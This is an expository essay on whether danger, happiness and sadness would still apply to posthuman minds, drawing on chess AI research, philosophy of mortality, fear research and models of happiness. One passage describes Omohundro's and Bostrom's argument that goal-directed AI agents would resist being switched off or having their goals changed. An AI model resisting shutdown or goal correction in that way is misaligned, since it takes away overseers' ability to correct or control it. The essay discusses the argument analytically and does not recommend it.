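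In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for concepts that humans did not already have, and asked whether people could learn them. They published a journal version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that AlphaZero's network represents each concept as a direction in the space of numbers it computes for a position, so a position has more of the concept the further it lies in that direction.

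To find such directions, they compared plans. In choosing a move, AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation that it rated best and a worse one that it had also considered, and recorded the network's activity at each step of both. They then looked for a list of numbers v, one for each unit in a layer of the network, that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

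Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the better plan, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of the worse plan. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the better plan at every step. (If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality goes the other way.) The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping it small pushes most of those numbers to zero, which makes the concept as simple as possible.

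Schut and colleagues filtered the method's candidate concepts for novelty and teachability. To test novelty, they compared the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on positions from grandmasters' games. In two of the later layers, the activity varied in more independent directions for AlphaZero's games, which suggested that those games contained something human games did not. The researchers kept only concepts that carried information found in AlphaZero's games and missing from the human ones. To test teachability, they showed examples of each concept to another AI agent that did not have it, and kept the concept if the agent then improved faster at positions of that kind.

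For each surviving concept, the researchers collected prototypes, which are chess puzzles whose solutions all use that concept. In one, White's queen and rooks threaten a weakened black king. Most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and press the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers found the concept difficult to name without oversimplifying, but they describe it roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

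Four of the world's leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They solved puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions to other puzzles that used the same concepts, and then took another test. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters' scores, which measured how well their moves agreed with AlphaZero's, suggest that they improved after studying the solutions, and that their comments showed they understood and appreciated the plans. With only four players, we cannot tell much about how large the effect would be in general, and part of any gain might come from practice with an unusual sort of puzzle. But the players apparently learned something that nobody had managed to put into words for them, which is how people learn many concepts from one another.

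Like Hanson's argument, the result suggests that a more capable system can have concepts we lack and still teach them to us. It does not show how many concepts would resist teaching, because the researchers had already discarded those that their AI student could not learn. A study of a different chess program, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, gives some reason to think that a gap remains. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level, and could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. They describe these layers as containing "alien representations", but the human concepts may still be present there in a form that their test failed to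 detect.

Neither chess study could have revealed an alien idea of what is good or bad, because the programs and the grandmasters all had the same goal, to win at chess. All the concepts that the researchers extracted from AlphaZero are ways to win. The queen's retreat surprised strong players because they thought it would not work, and once they saw that it did, they had no further reason to object. A posthuman's idea of happiness would be more like a new goal, which the grandmasters never had to learn.

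## Would danger mean anything to beings who can be restored from copies?

Danger is easier to examine than happiness because we can break it into parts. A person is in danger when she has something to lose, there is some chance that she will lose it, and she has limited power to prevent the loss. A toddler wandering beside a garden pond is in danger. Her mother has just as much to lose but is not in danger, because she could stand up if she fell in. The loss also can't be certain, since nobody would say that a man who has stepped off the roof of a skyscraper is in danger of hitting the pavement.

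Danger would stop applying to posthumans only if a Singularity removed at least one of these conditions. It is unlikely to leave them with nothing to lose, because they would then have to care about nothing. It would certainly give them more power to prevent losses, but they would also have to deal with one another, and a clever defender is not much safer if the attacker is equally clever. The remaining condition is the chance of loss, which science fiction has a standard way of removing: backups. In Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, people back themselves up and are restored after a misfortune, which might be a cold or an assassination. If an assassination is about as serious as a cold, it is fair to ask whether the word "danger" still has a use.

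### Scheffler's argument from mortality

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), as the science fiction writers never did, that the concepts of "loss, illness, injury, harm, risk, and danger" get much of their content from our knowledge that our lives are limited, that death could come at any moment, and that it will certainly come in the end. In a life without death, he thinks, the meaning of all these concepts would be in question, as would the meaning of health, safety and benefit. He also argues that because we make every choice knowing that our time is limited, beings with unlimited time would effectively make no human decisions.

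A broken leg shows the appeal of Scheffler's claim. A walker who breaks her leg might spend two of her limited number of months stuck at home, and on a remote mountain the injury might kill her. If she could not die, she would have as many months left after the accident as before. But her leg would still hurt, which suggests that the claim is too strong.

In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher notes that Scheffler offers little support for the claim beyond pointing out how much of life we spend avoiding harm and seeking safety. Danaher is largely persuaded anyway, but he thinks the argument applies only to beings who cannot die even if they want to. He distinguishes them from beings who no longer age but can still die of an injury or perhaps a disease, and from beings who can die only by choosing to.

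As far as anyone knows, no technology could produce beings who cannot die. A mind that runs on computers needs hardware and energy, and both can fail. Posthumans with backups need not die, but they could, so they are most like people who no longer age. Danaher expects some of Scheffler's argument to apply to beings who need not die. If they could die only by choice, he thinks ideas such as loss, illness and safety would change deeply, though he finds it difficult to say how.

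In the abstract of *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler calls the fear of death reasonable, even though he thinks we need to die to stay confident that our activities are worthwhile. He adds that this confidence depends far more on other people outliving us than on our own survival. If he is right about that, much of what people have at stake lies outside their own lives, so someone who could not die could still be afraid for their city.

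### Ferrero's forking paths

Some losses have little to do with how long someone lives. Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, lists pain, disappointment, and the loss of standing that comes with betrayal or neglect. An immortal would still suffer while she was in pain, whatever happened later, and she would still lose something if her closest friend betrayed her, even if they made up a thousand years afterwards.

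Ferrero agrees that other losses depend on our being limited in some way, but he thinks Scheffler has picked the wrong limit. He thinks the limit that matters is that choosing one thing often means giving up another for good. He calls this a structural scarcity of opportunities, and compares a life to a journey through a garden of forking paths, many of which close once the traveller has passed them. Even someone who lives for ever can lose an opportunity permanently. If two stars are about to explode at opposite ends of the galaxy, an immortal astronomer who can reach only one in time will lose the chance to see the other explode, and could regret that for ever.

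Ferrero argues that scarcity is what matters by describing a life without it. Every option has an equally good substitute or comes round again, mistakes and delays do no harm, and there is time to try everything in any order. Martha Nussbaum's Greek gods, who can do whatever they want whenever they want, live rather like this. Such a life would have no urgency and hardly any risk. But the same would be true of a mortal who died only after enjoying everything on offer. So death is neither necessary nor sufficient for the sort of loss Scheffler has in mind.

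Scheffler's supporters could answer that any endless life would eventually turn into this one, because in infinite time everything happens to everybody. Ferrero finds that philosophers assume this without arguing for it. The even numbers go on for ever and never include seven, and a life might likewise go on for ever without returning to a path that has closed. He offers this only as a conjecture about what we can conceive, not as a claim that our universe would allow such a life. But Scheffler's claim is also about what we can conceive, so the conjecture is enough to put it in doubt.

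Restoring a person from a backup gives her a second chance but leaves the rest of the world as it is. If an upload dies on the way to her brother's wedding and wakes from a backup a week later, she has still missed the wedding. She could undo everything only if she lived alone in a simulation and could reset it along with any simulated inhabitants. She would then come close to the life without scarcity, and the writers would have a decent case that "danger" no longer applied to her. But her simulation would still run on a computer in a world she could not reset.

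Ferrero also discusses people who might live for ever but have no guarantee of it, and who survive through skill and luck. He points out that they might have more to lose than we do, because an early death could deprive them of an infinitely long life.

### Three copies and a common cause

How much safer would backups make somebody? Suppose an upload keeps three copies of herself in different places. Each copy has a probability of 0.01 of failing in any year, the failures are independent of one another, and at the end of each year she replaces any copy that has failed. She dies only if all three fail in the same year, and the probability of that is

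0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. When an event has the same probability q every year, the average wait for it is 1/q years, so on these figures she can expect to live for a million years.

Now add a single cause that would destroy every copy at once, with a probability of only 1 in 10,000 a year. Her annual probability of death becomes

q = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

where c is the probability of the common cause, p is the probability that any one copy fails by itself, and n is the number of copies. For three copies, q is about 0.000101, and she can expect to live for about 10,000 years. The common cause has cut her life expectancy by about 99 per cent. The table gives the result for different numbers of copies.

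| Copies | Annual chance that all fail separately | Annual chance of death from either cause | Expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 99 | 99 years |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 5,000 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 9,900 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years |

The second copy makes an enormous difference. The fourth adds only about a century to her average survival time, and no number of further copies would raise that average past 10,000 years. After that, she can become much safer only by reducing the risk from the common cause. With three copies, she has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the first thousand years and about a 36 per cent chance of surviving ten thousand. If nobody replaced the failed copies, three of them would last only about 183 years on average, even without a common cause.

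The probabilities are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Once someone has enough copies, accidents that strike one copy at a time hardly matter, and nearly all the remaining danger comes from whatever the copies have in common. Irish potato crops failed this way in the 1840s. Many farmers grew a single variety, the Lumper, by replanting pieces of the previous year's crop, so their plants were near-perfect copies of one another and blight killed them together.

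For an upload, the equivalent of blight might be a flaw in the software that every copy runs on. Kurzweil made much the same point to Doctorow, predicting that everything would become software and that complex ecosystems would always have parasites. He called malicious software today's most important battlefield. A posthuman might therefore be unafraid to walk along a cliff edge but terrified of a routine software update. Anyone who knew about the copies could easily understand her fear, even if it looked odd to others.

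The writers could reply that people would rarely think about a danger so remote. If the upload's mind ran a million times faster than ours, 10,000 years would feel like ten billion to her, and her chance of dying in what felt like a year would be about one in ten billion. She might well go for what felt like centuries without thinking about death. But people can keep a concept through long periods when they don't need it, as we have kept the concept of smallpox since the disease was eradicated.

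### Dangers that copying creates

The calculation counts only complete destruction, but much of what could go wrong for an upload would leave her alive. Philosophers have a fairly standard way to say when an event is bad for somebody, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) calls comparativism. You compare how good the person's life is, taken as a whole, with how good it would have been if the event had not happened:

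V(S, E) = IV(S, W_E) − IV(S, W_~E)

Here V(S, E) is the value of event E for person S. IV(S, W_E) is the total of the good and bad things in S's life in the actual world, where E happens, and IV(S, W_~E) is the same total in the most similar world where it does not. If V is negative, the event harms S. For instance, if S's life is worth 90 with an accident and would have been worth 100 without it, the accident has a value of −10. The formula does not require anybody to die, and it works as well for a life of ten thousand years as for one of eighty, provided the totals are finite.

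Restoration can be harmful in this sense because the upload's backup contains nothing that happened after she made it. Suppose she copies herself on Monday, falls in love with a man on Wednesday and dies in an accident on Friday. On Saturday her friends start the Monday copy, who has never met him. She has lost something important, even though she will never remember having had it. Copying herself more often would reduce the loss, but she could still lose whatever happened after the latest copy.

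The woman who wakes on Saturday may also not be the one who died. If we are essentially animals, as some philosophers believe, a copy in a computer is somebody else, and a backup does no more to save the upload's life than an identical twin would. If a person continues as long as her memories and character do, she survives, losing only those few days. Doctorow, who raises the question himself, suggests testing a restored copy by checking whether it answers questions as you would, but then notices that he could no longer answer as he did seventeen years earlier. Kurzweil replied that our brains also replace their material constantly, so what continues is a pattern, which a sufficiently good copy preserves. He may be right, but someone who doubted it would have good reason to consider death as great a danger as we do.

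Copies also create a risk of theft. A criminal who obtained a copy could run it, interrogate it for its secrets, or force it to work without the original knowing. If each of the upload's three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen each year, the chance of at least one theft is about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times her chance of dying. Each additional copy would slightly reduce her risk of destruction but slightly increase her risk of theft.

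Perhaps the most disturbing possibility is that someone could alter a copy before it woke. An enemy might edit the upload's backup so that she no longer loves her children. She would wake feeling well and have no wish to change back, though before the edit she would presumably have gone to great lengths to prevent it. People already face something similar when dementia changes someone's character or a cult recruits their child. Ferrero considers the idea that rational agents have to keep their minds unified against forces that might divide them, and could fail at this even if nothing physical threatened them. A posthuman who could edit her own mind might be more exposed to that kind of failure than we are.

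### Why almost any goal makes destruction a setback

The posthumans in the examples so far want fairly human things, but a mind with stranger aims would still usually have a reason to avoid destruction. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot might resist being switched off, even if its designers had never given it a wish to survive, because it could not play chess once it was off. Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive whether or not it values its own life. Philosophers call such a reason instrumental, because survival is a means to something else.

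This means that beings very unlike us could also be in danger. Even a superintelligence that wanted only to build park benches would have something to lose and a reason to protect itself.

But the argument doesn't hold for every goal. A machine whose only goal is to win this afternoon's game has no reason to survive past it, and one whose goal is its own destruction would treat a rescuer as the danger. The argument also assumes a system that plans for its own future. A thermostat has a goal of sorts, but it doesn't plan. Even an agent with an instrumental reason to survive can have a better reason to sacrifice itself, as a parent may when a child is trapped in a burning house.

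Copies further weaken the reason to survive. If an identical program will carry on building benches, destroying this one barely affects the goal. Bostrom accepted that software agents able to copy themselves easily might not care much what happened to any particular body or copy. He thought they would have a more basic reason to keep their goals from changing, since a future version with different goals would stop working towards the present ones. Such agents might therefore see an attempt to change their goals much as humans see attempted murder.

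The bench-builder's project would be in danger, but whether the bench-builder itself would be is also debatable. If it felt nothing, many philosophers would say that a fire could frustrate its goal without harming it. We could still call this danger, as we often do with a plan or a building, but in a weaker sense than the danger that makes us anxious for a person.

### A woman without fear

A chess robot could presumably avoid destruction without fearing it. Humans can also be in danger without feeling fear, so the robot's lack of fear would not by itself make its danger unlike ours. The clearest known human case is an American woman whom researchers call S.M. A rare genetic condition, Urbach-Wiethe disease, destroyed her amygdala, a region on each side of the brain that plays a large part in fear. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal.

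*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to frighten S.M. She had often told the researchers that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them, so they took her to an exotic pet shop. She held a snake for more than three minutes, stroking its scales and touching its tongue, and never rated her fear above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. She asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept warning her that they might bite, and someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. When asked why she wanted to touch them, she said she was curious. At a haunted house, she led a group of strangers through the dark corridors, rated her fear at 0 throughout, and frightened an actor playing a monster by poking its head. She felt little or no fear while watching ten scary film clips, and enjoyed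 one enough to ask for the film's title.

The researchers also asked her to rate 50 emotion words three times a day in an electronic diary. Over three months and 156 entries, she consistently gave "afraid", "scared", "nervous" and "fearful" the lowest possible rating, while "fearless" had the highest average. She reported every other basic emotion at some point.

People have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. Police reports support her account of these events, which she told the researchers made her upset and angry, but not afraid. She was in danger from the knife even though it did not frighten her. Feinstein and colleagues think her lack of fear has probably put her in danger more often, because she has great difficulty noticing threats and learning to avoid them.

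A later experiment produced fear with hardly any danger. In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues, 2013), S.M. and a pair of identical twins with similar damage inhaled a gas that was 35 per cent carbon dioxide. Laboratories often use this method, which causes a feeling of suffocation that usually passes within a minute. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) reports that all three women panicked, compared with 3 of 12 healthy volunteers. The women gasped and tried to tear off their masks. Many of the volunteers had grown nervous beforehand, sweating as their heart rates rose, but the three women had shown no fear until they inhaled.

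Jarrett (2013), in *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala*, adds that the women panicked again when the researchers repeated the test, but stayed calm when they breathed ordinary air. The patients and volunteers who panicked reported about equal fear. The researchers suggest that threats we see or hear cause fear through the amygdala, while a signal from inside the body, such as too much carbon dioxide, can reach other parts of the brain directly. The comparison with the volunteers is rough because there were only three patients, all of them unusual, but their panic was clear.

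Neuroscientists still disagree about what the amygdala does. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, in the Martinos Center's *It's All in the Eyes*, says that people don't need it to experience or perceive fear, and that it more likely helps them learn about threats and rewards. In an experiment described in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, electrical stimulation of the amygdala produced bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat in eight people, but only one reported feeling afraid. Danger, the body's reaction to it and the feeling of fear don't always occur together, whoever is right about the amygdala.

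Removing fear from posthuman minds would therefore not remove danger. Engineers would have to replace fear with something else, though, because knowing that the snakes could bite did not stop S.M. from reaching for them. A posthuman might be directly averse to harm without feeling dread, or might act on its calculations more reliably than people do. Either would be strange to live with, but we could understand its purpose.

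S.M. also seems to understand the concept of fear. She told the researchers that most people would find the films frightening, and she uses words like "fear" appropriately in conversation. Jarrett asks how the three women knew that what they felt in the mask was fear, if they normally lived without it. S.M. may have remembered it, since the University of Iowa says she last felt terror before the disease took hold in adolescence. A posthuman who had never felt fear would have no such memory and might not know what fear feels like. It could still learn what "danger" means by finding out what people can lose.

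## Would happiness and sadness survive the redesign of minds?

Happiness is at least partly a feeling, so redesigning how minds feel could affect it more directly than it would affect danger. S.M. could be in danger without feeling afraid, but it would be odd to call someone happy who felt nothing. Engineers who could remove fear might also remove pain and sadness. Some people doubt that happiness would survive this, because they think we are happy only by comparison with something worse.

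### Happiness as relief

In a Christmas essay for the weekly *Tribune*, signed John Freeman (1943), George Orwell argued that people seem unable to describe happiness, "nor perhaps to imagine" it, except by contrast. He thought Charles Dickens could make happy people convincing and utopian writers could not. The Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* are in high spirits because for once they have enough to eat. The people in H. G. Wells's utopias have enough every day, and Orwell doubted that anyone really wanted to join them. He compared the makers of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. He thought descriptions of Heaven failed just as badly, though preachers can describe Hell in terrifying detail. Even the old songs in praise of spring, he thought, were about relief, since spring meant milk, green vegetables and fresh meat after months of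 salt pork in a smoky hut.

Orwell's evidence comes from books, so it supports the point about describing happiness much better than the point about imagining it. Neither point implies that lasting happiness is impossible. Contented people may just be hard to write about. Orwell wanted a world in which Tiny Tim's illness would be unthinkable, though he thought socialists should aim at human brotherhood and that happiness might always be a by-product. If he is right, posthuman happiness might be real even if it looks unconvincing in writing.

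In Hanson's 1998 discussion, Damien Broderick reported a similar view from people who disliked the idea of living indefinitely. They asked what would make life sweet without the pain of losing it. Broderick agreed that food tastes best when we are hungry, but asked whether we are happy in our health only because someone else, or we ourselves in the future, might die in agony from cancer. He hoped not, and thought the argument sounded like the consolation of prisoners afraid to try to escape.

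An experiment gives him some support. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, tracked people's happiness while they and a partner received rewards. Unequal rewards lowered average happiness whether they favoured the participant or the partner. So these people, at least, did not generally need somebody else to be worse off to be happy, though a laboratory game is very different from cancer.

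The remark about hunger is harder to deal with. A hungry person enjoys her dinner more because of how she felt an hour earlier. If engineers removed all her bad experiences, they would remove that contrast too.

### Would a speck of dust become torture?

In *Serious Stories*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky starts from the advice that fiction needs conflict. He asks whether a speck of dust in the eye would become the new torture if people never experienced anything worse.

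For one kind of mind, this question has no meaning. An expected utility maximiser is an idealised agent that assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome and chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose such an agent gives a quiet evening a utility of 0, a feast 30 and a burnt hand −50. Someone offers it a 90 per cent chance of the feast with a 10 per cent chance of the burn. The average is

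0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (−50) = 22

so it prefers the gamble to the quiet evening. Now add 1,000 to every utility. The quiet evening is worth 1,000 and the gamble is worth

0.9 × 1,030 + 0.1 × 950 = 1,022

The gamble is still better by 22. Because the probabilities add up to 1, adding a constant to every utility raises every option's average by that constant, so no choice changes. Only the gaps between outcomes matter, so Yudkowsky says that the old and new numbers are literally the same utility function. The function has no special point where pleasant outcomes end and painful ones begin. If burns became impossible, the feast would still be 30 better than the quiet evening, and no other outcome would drop to take the burn's place.

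Yudkowsky points out that the human brain has separate circuits for positive and negative feedback, so for us less pleasure does seem to be different from more pain. People also get used to what they have. He observes that someone who remembers starving will appreciate a loaf of bread more than someone who has only ever known cake.

### Better than expected

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, expressed this sort of adjustment as a formula. They gave 26 people £20 each and scanned their brains while each person made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. Participants won an average of £28.51 but finished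 no happier than they had started. Their average rating was 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

The formula that best explained the ratings was

Happinessₜ = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

where each sum runs over every choice j from the first to the most recent, t. CR is the certain reward, if the person took the sure amount. If they gambled instead, EV is the gamble's expected value, meaning its average payoff, and RPE is the reward prediction error, the amount by which the result beat that average. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how strongly each of these affects a particular person, and w₀ is a constant. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes older events count for less.

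Suppose someone takes a gamble that pays either £2 or nothing. Its expected value is £1, so winning is a surprise of +1 and getting nothing is a surprise of −1. In a gamble between getting nothing and losing £2, getting nothing is a surprise of +1. The same result can therefore raise or lower a person's happiness, depending on the alternative. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that passengers would on average feel better about a one-hour flight delay if the airline had first warned them of a 50 per cent chance of waiting six hours.

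All three weights were positive on average, and surprises mattered more than expected values. The average γ was 0.61, so £1 won five choices earlier had 0.61⁵, or about 8 per cent, of the effect of £1 won just now. The formula explained a little under half of the variation in the ratings. In an experiment with 21 people, the researchers never revealed the results of some gambles, but choosing one with a good expected value still made people happier. To check whether people were just reporting their winnings, another experiment, with 22 people, kept the running total on the screen, and the pattern was the same. Many people took part in more than one of these experiments, so a telephone version of the game was a better check. Its 18,420 players gave over 200,000 ratings, which showed the same pattern. FORRT, a site that tracks replications, also lists a preregistered study from 2021 that mostly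 confirmed the results.

The formula needs some refinement. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a task that separated the size of a reward from the chance of getting it. They found that happiness depended on surprises about the chance, which people could learn from, and not on surprises about the size, which taught them nothing useful.

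To see how surprise could produce hedonic adaptation, the drift of feelings back towards a baseline, suppose that a woman's daily reward has long been 10 and suddenly rises to 20. Each day her expectation closes half the gap between what she expected and what she got. On the first day she expects 10 and gets 20, a surprise of 10. On the second she expects 15, so the surprise is 5, and on the third it is 2.5. On day n it is

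10 × (½)ⁿ⁻¹

and by the tenth day it is about 0.02. If her reward then falls back to 10, she gets a surprise of almost −10 from an amount that used to suit her perfectly well.

This calculation includes only the surprises. In the full formula she would stay somewhat happier than before, because w₂ is positive and expecting 20 is pleasant in itself. Rutledge and colleagues measured happiness over minutes, in a game that told people the odds, so we can only guess that the same process works over months and years. They claim only that continually updated expectations would be consistent with the way people adapt to lasting changes in their lives.

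In the same example, suppose the woman now expects 20, and a speck of dust in her eye reduces her day to 19. The surprise is −1, the same as if she had expected 10 and got 9. Getting used to a better life changes what counts as normal, but it doesn't by itself make small losses feel large. For the speck to become torture, her brain would also have to rescale losses, for instance by dividing each one by the worst she had ever experienced. If that was 10, the speck would register as 0.1. If engineers had protected her from every loss greater than 1, the speck would register as 1, as bad as the worst thing she could have felt before.

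Natural brains plausibly stretch the scale in this way because they can register only a limited number of differences in feeling. A thermometer with only twenty marks is most useful if the marks cover the temperatures it will measure. Similarly, an economic study discussed by Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) found that if a creature can feel only so good or so bad, and cannot tell nearly equal values apart, evolution will favour feelings that adapt and depend on comparisons. But engineers could make a thermometer with more marks, and Yudkowsky guesses that they could also build minds for which a speck of dust remains trivial and each roast goose is as delightful as the last.

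### Why dissatisfaction can be useful

Engineers might have a reason to leave adaptation in place, though. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey and colleagues tested whether it helps simple computer programs to learn. The programs, which they call agents, moved around a grid of 49 squares looking for food, and learned from trial and error which moves led to reward. An agent's "objective" reward r was 1 on the food square, −1 on a poisoned square and 0 elsewhere. But the agents learned from a "subjective" reward f, which could also depend on expectations and comparisons:

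f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here Q is the agent's current estimate of how good the move is, so r − Q is a kind of surprise, and ρ is a fixed aspiration level that the designer chooses. These weights are separate from those in the happiness formula. The researchers tried many settings and kept the best for each type of agent. The table shows the average objective reward that the best agents collected when the food stayed in one place and when it moved every 1,250 steps.

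| Subjective reward depends on | Food stays put (2,500 steps) | Food moves (5,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Expectation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps because an agent with an aspiration of 0.9 gets −0.9 from every empty square, so it prefers squares it hasn't tried. Expectation helps an agent move on when the food disappears. In a smaller test world, an agent that learned only from objective reward came to value the food square so highly that it waited there long after the food had gone. Agents with expectations and aspirations never valued the square as highly, and soon left.

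Dubey and colleagues then used an agent's subjective reward as a measure of its momentary happiness, which they admit is a very simple definition. The agents that collected the most food tended to be moderately unhappy. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 would be happy by this measure, because it would get a subjective reward of 0.1 from every empty square, but it would most likely never find the food.

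So a posthuman that never got used to anything might have trouble coping with a changing world. But the agents that benefited were very simple, and dissatisfaction is not the only way to make a learner explore. In another test, the agents chose among ten options with random payoffs, like slot machines. A standard algorithm that tracks its uncertainty about each option, and has no aspirations, collected more than any of the comparing agents. It did worse than them when the payoffs suddenly changed, but it wasn't designed for that. When all the options were nearly equal, comparison gave no advantage and only made the agents dissatisfied. The researchers also suggest that some higher-level control might keep an agent happy once it was performing well enough.

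### Pearce's gradients of bliss

A mind that predicted almost everything would have few surprises, good or bad. If its feelings followed the formula of Rutledge and colleagues, they would hardly change from day to day, and its happiness would depend mostly on the pleasure of expecting good things and on the constant w₀. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* applies the formula to people with depression and interprets w₀ as a person's baseline mood. A designer who wanted happier minds could try to raise w₀.

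The British philosopher David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, proposes something very similar. His book *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) argues that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will abolish suffering in all sentient life. He predicts that the world's last unpleasant experience will have a known date. According to EA Forum's *David Pearce*, he wants "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", in which people would always feel good but would feel better or worse as things went well or badly. He prefers this to constant maximum pleasure, which would leave people with no reason to do one thing rather than another.

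Suppose a woman's mood ranges from −50 in agony to 50 at her happiest, and engineers shift the whole range up by 100, so that it runs from 50 to 150. When she touches a hot stove, her mood drops from 120 to 60. Before the change, it would have dropped from 20 to −40. The drop is the same size, so she has just as much reason to pull her hand away, but even with a burnt hand she feels better than she ever did before the change.

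The engineers have in effect added a constant to her utilities, so most of her choices would stay the same. An observer who saw only those choices could not tell whether she was moving between pleasure and pain or between great pleasure and greater pleasure. But her choices about being unconscious might reveal the difference. If dreamless sleep counts as 0, someone at −40 would rather sleep through the next hour, while someone at 60 would rather stay awake. She could also tell people how she felt.

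It is less clear whether she could be sad. If her brother died, her mood might fall to 55 and stay there for months. She might think about him constantly, lose interest in her work and wish he were alive, and anyone who knew her would call this grief. But if sadness has to feel bad, she would not be sad, and the concept would not apply to her, just as "danger" might not apply to beings with nothing to lose. Readers would still understand what had happened to her, and some might feel she had lost something worth keeping.

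Pearce also needs the new feelings to last. If her brain got used to 120 and stretched its scale, a drop to 60 might become agony after all. According to Qualia Computing, a website sympathetic to Pearce, neuroscience has shown that pleasure and reinforcement can each occur without the other. If that is right, engineers might be able to keep the signals that help a mind learn and change only how they feel. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations blur the related distinction between liking something and wanting it.

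### Yudkowsky's path of courage

Yudkowsky thinks Pearce is very probably right that abolishing suffering is feasible, but he isn't sure that people should want it. He describes an alternative, the "path of courage", which would remove only the kind of pain that grinds down or destroys a mind, and would make people strong enough to bear the rest. It would still hurt to put a finger in a fire, break a leg or break up with a lover, but there would be "no broken people", and nobody would starve.

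This future would keep ordinary happiness and sadness almost unchanged. Yudkowsky says we could write stories about its people and they could read ours. He prefers it partly because he worries that deleting large parts of human nature might reduce it to something much simpler, such as a mind that only maximises its expected pleasure.

He also gives reasons to doubt his preference. He may just find it easier to sympathise with people more like him. And people who grew up on the path of courage, having never known AIDS or slavery, would not think their world had already changed enough. They might go on to abolish heartbreak, and he wonders whether *Romeo and Juliet* would eventually seem like a relic of a forgotten world.

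This is perhaps the most convincing way for the science fiction writers' worry to come true, because nobody along the way would have to do anything strange. But a story can become irrelevant long before it stops making sense. Children who have never missed a meal can easily follow "Hansel and Gretel", in which parents abandon their children in the forest because the family has nothing to eat. Those readers have at least been hungry before lunch, however, and people who had never felt any kind of loss would have less experience to draw on.

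### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, has already lived for more than seventy years with very little pain, anxiety or fear. Researchers learned of her when she was in her sixties, after operations hurt her much less than her doctors expected. Boing Boing's *The woman who can't feel pain, fear, or anxiety* reports that she rated her pain at zero out of ten after a hip replacement. Childbirth did not hurt her either, according to Science Friday's *What Can We Learn From A Woman Who Feels No Pain?* (2023).

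Researchers at University College London traced her condition to rare mutations, including one in a gene called FAAH-OUT. Technology Networks' *The Genetic Root of a Woman's Inability To Feel Pain* explains that this mutation reduces the activity of another gene, FAAH, and that this affects processes involved in mood and wound healing. She heals faster than most people. Medical Xpress (2023) adds that the researchers found changes in two other genes, one linked to mood and the other to the body's natural opioids, and that these changes may also contribute to her low anxiety and fear.

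She has often been injured without noticing. Forbes' *No Pain, FAAH-OUT* (2023) reports that she broke her arm roller-skating as a child and had no idea until her mother saw it hanging strangely. She has also burned herself and noticed only when she smelled it. Other rare conditions leave people with no sense of pain at all from birth, and The Conversation notes that these people often injure themselves. Yudkowsky says they have to inspect their bodies regularly for cuts and burns. He thinks an urge to avoid damage could replace pain without being unpleasant, but these people lack such an urge, so they rely on habit and attention. A posthuman who felt no pain would need something more reliable than habit and attention, and harder to ignore than a warning light.

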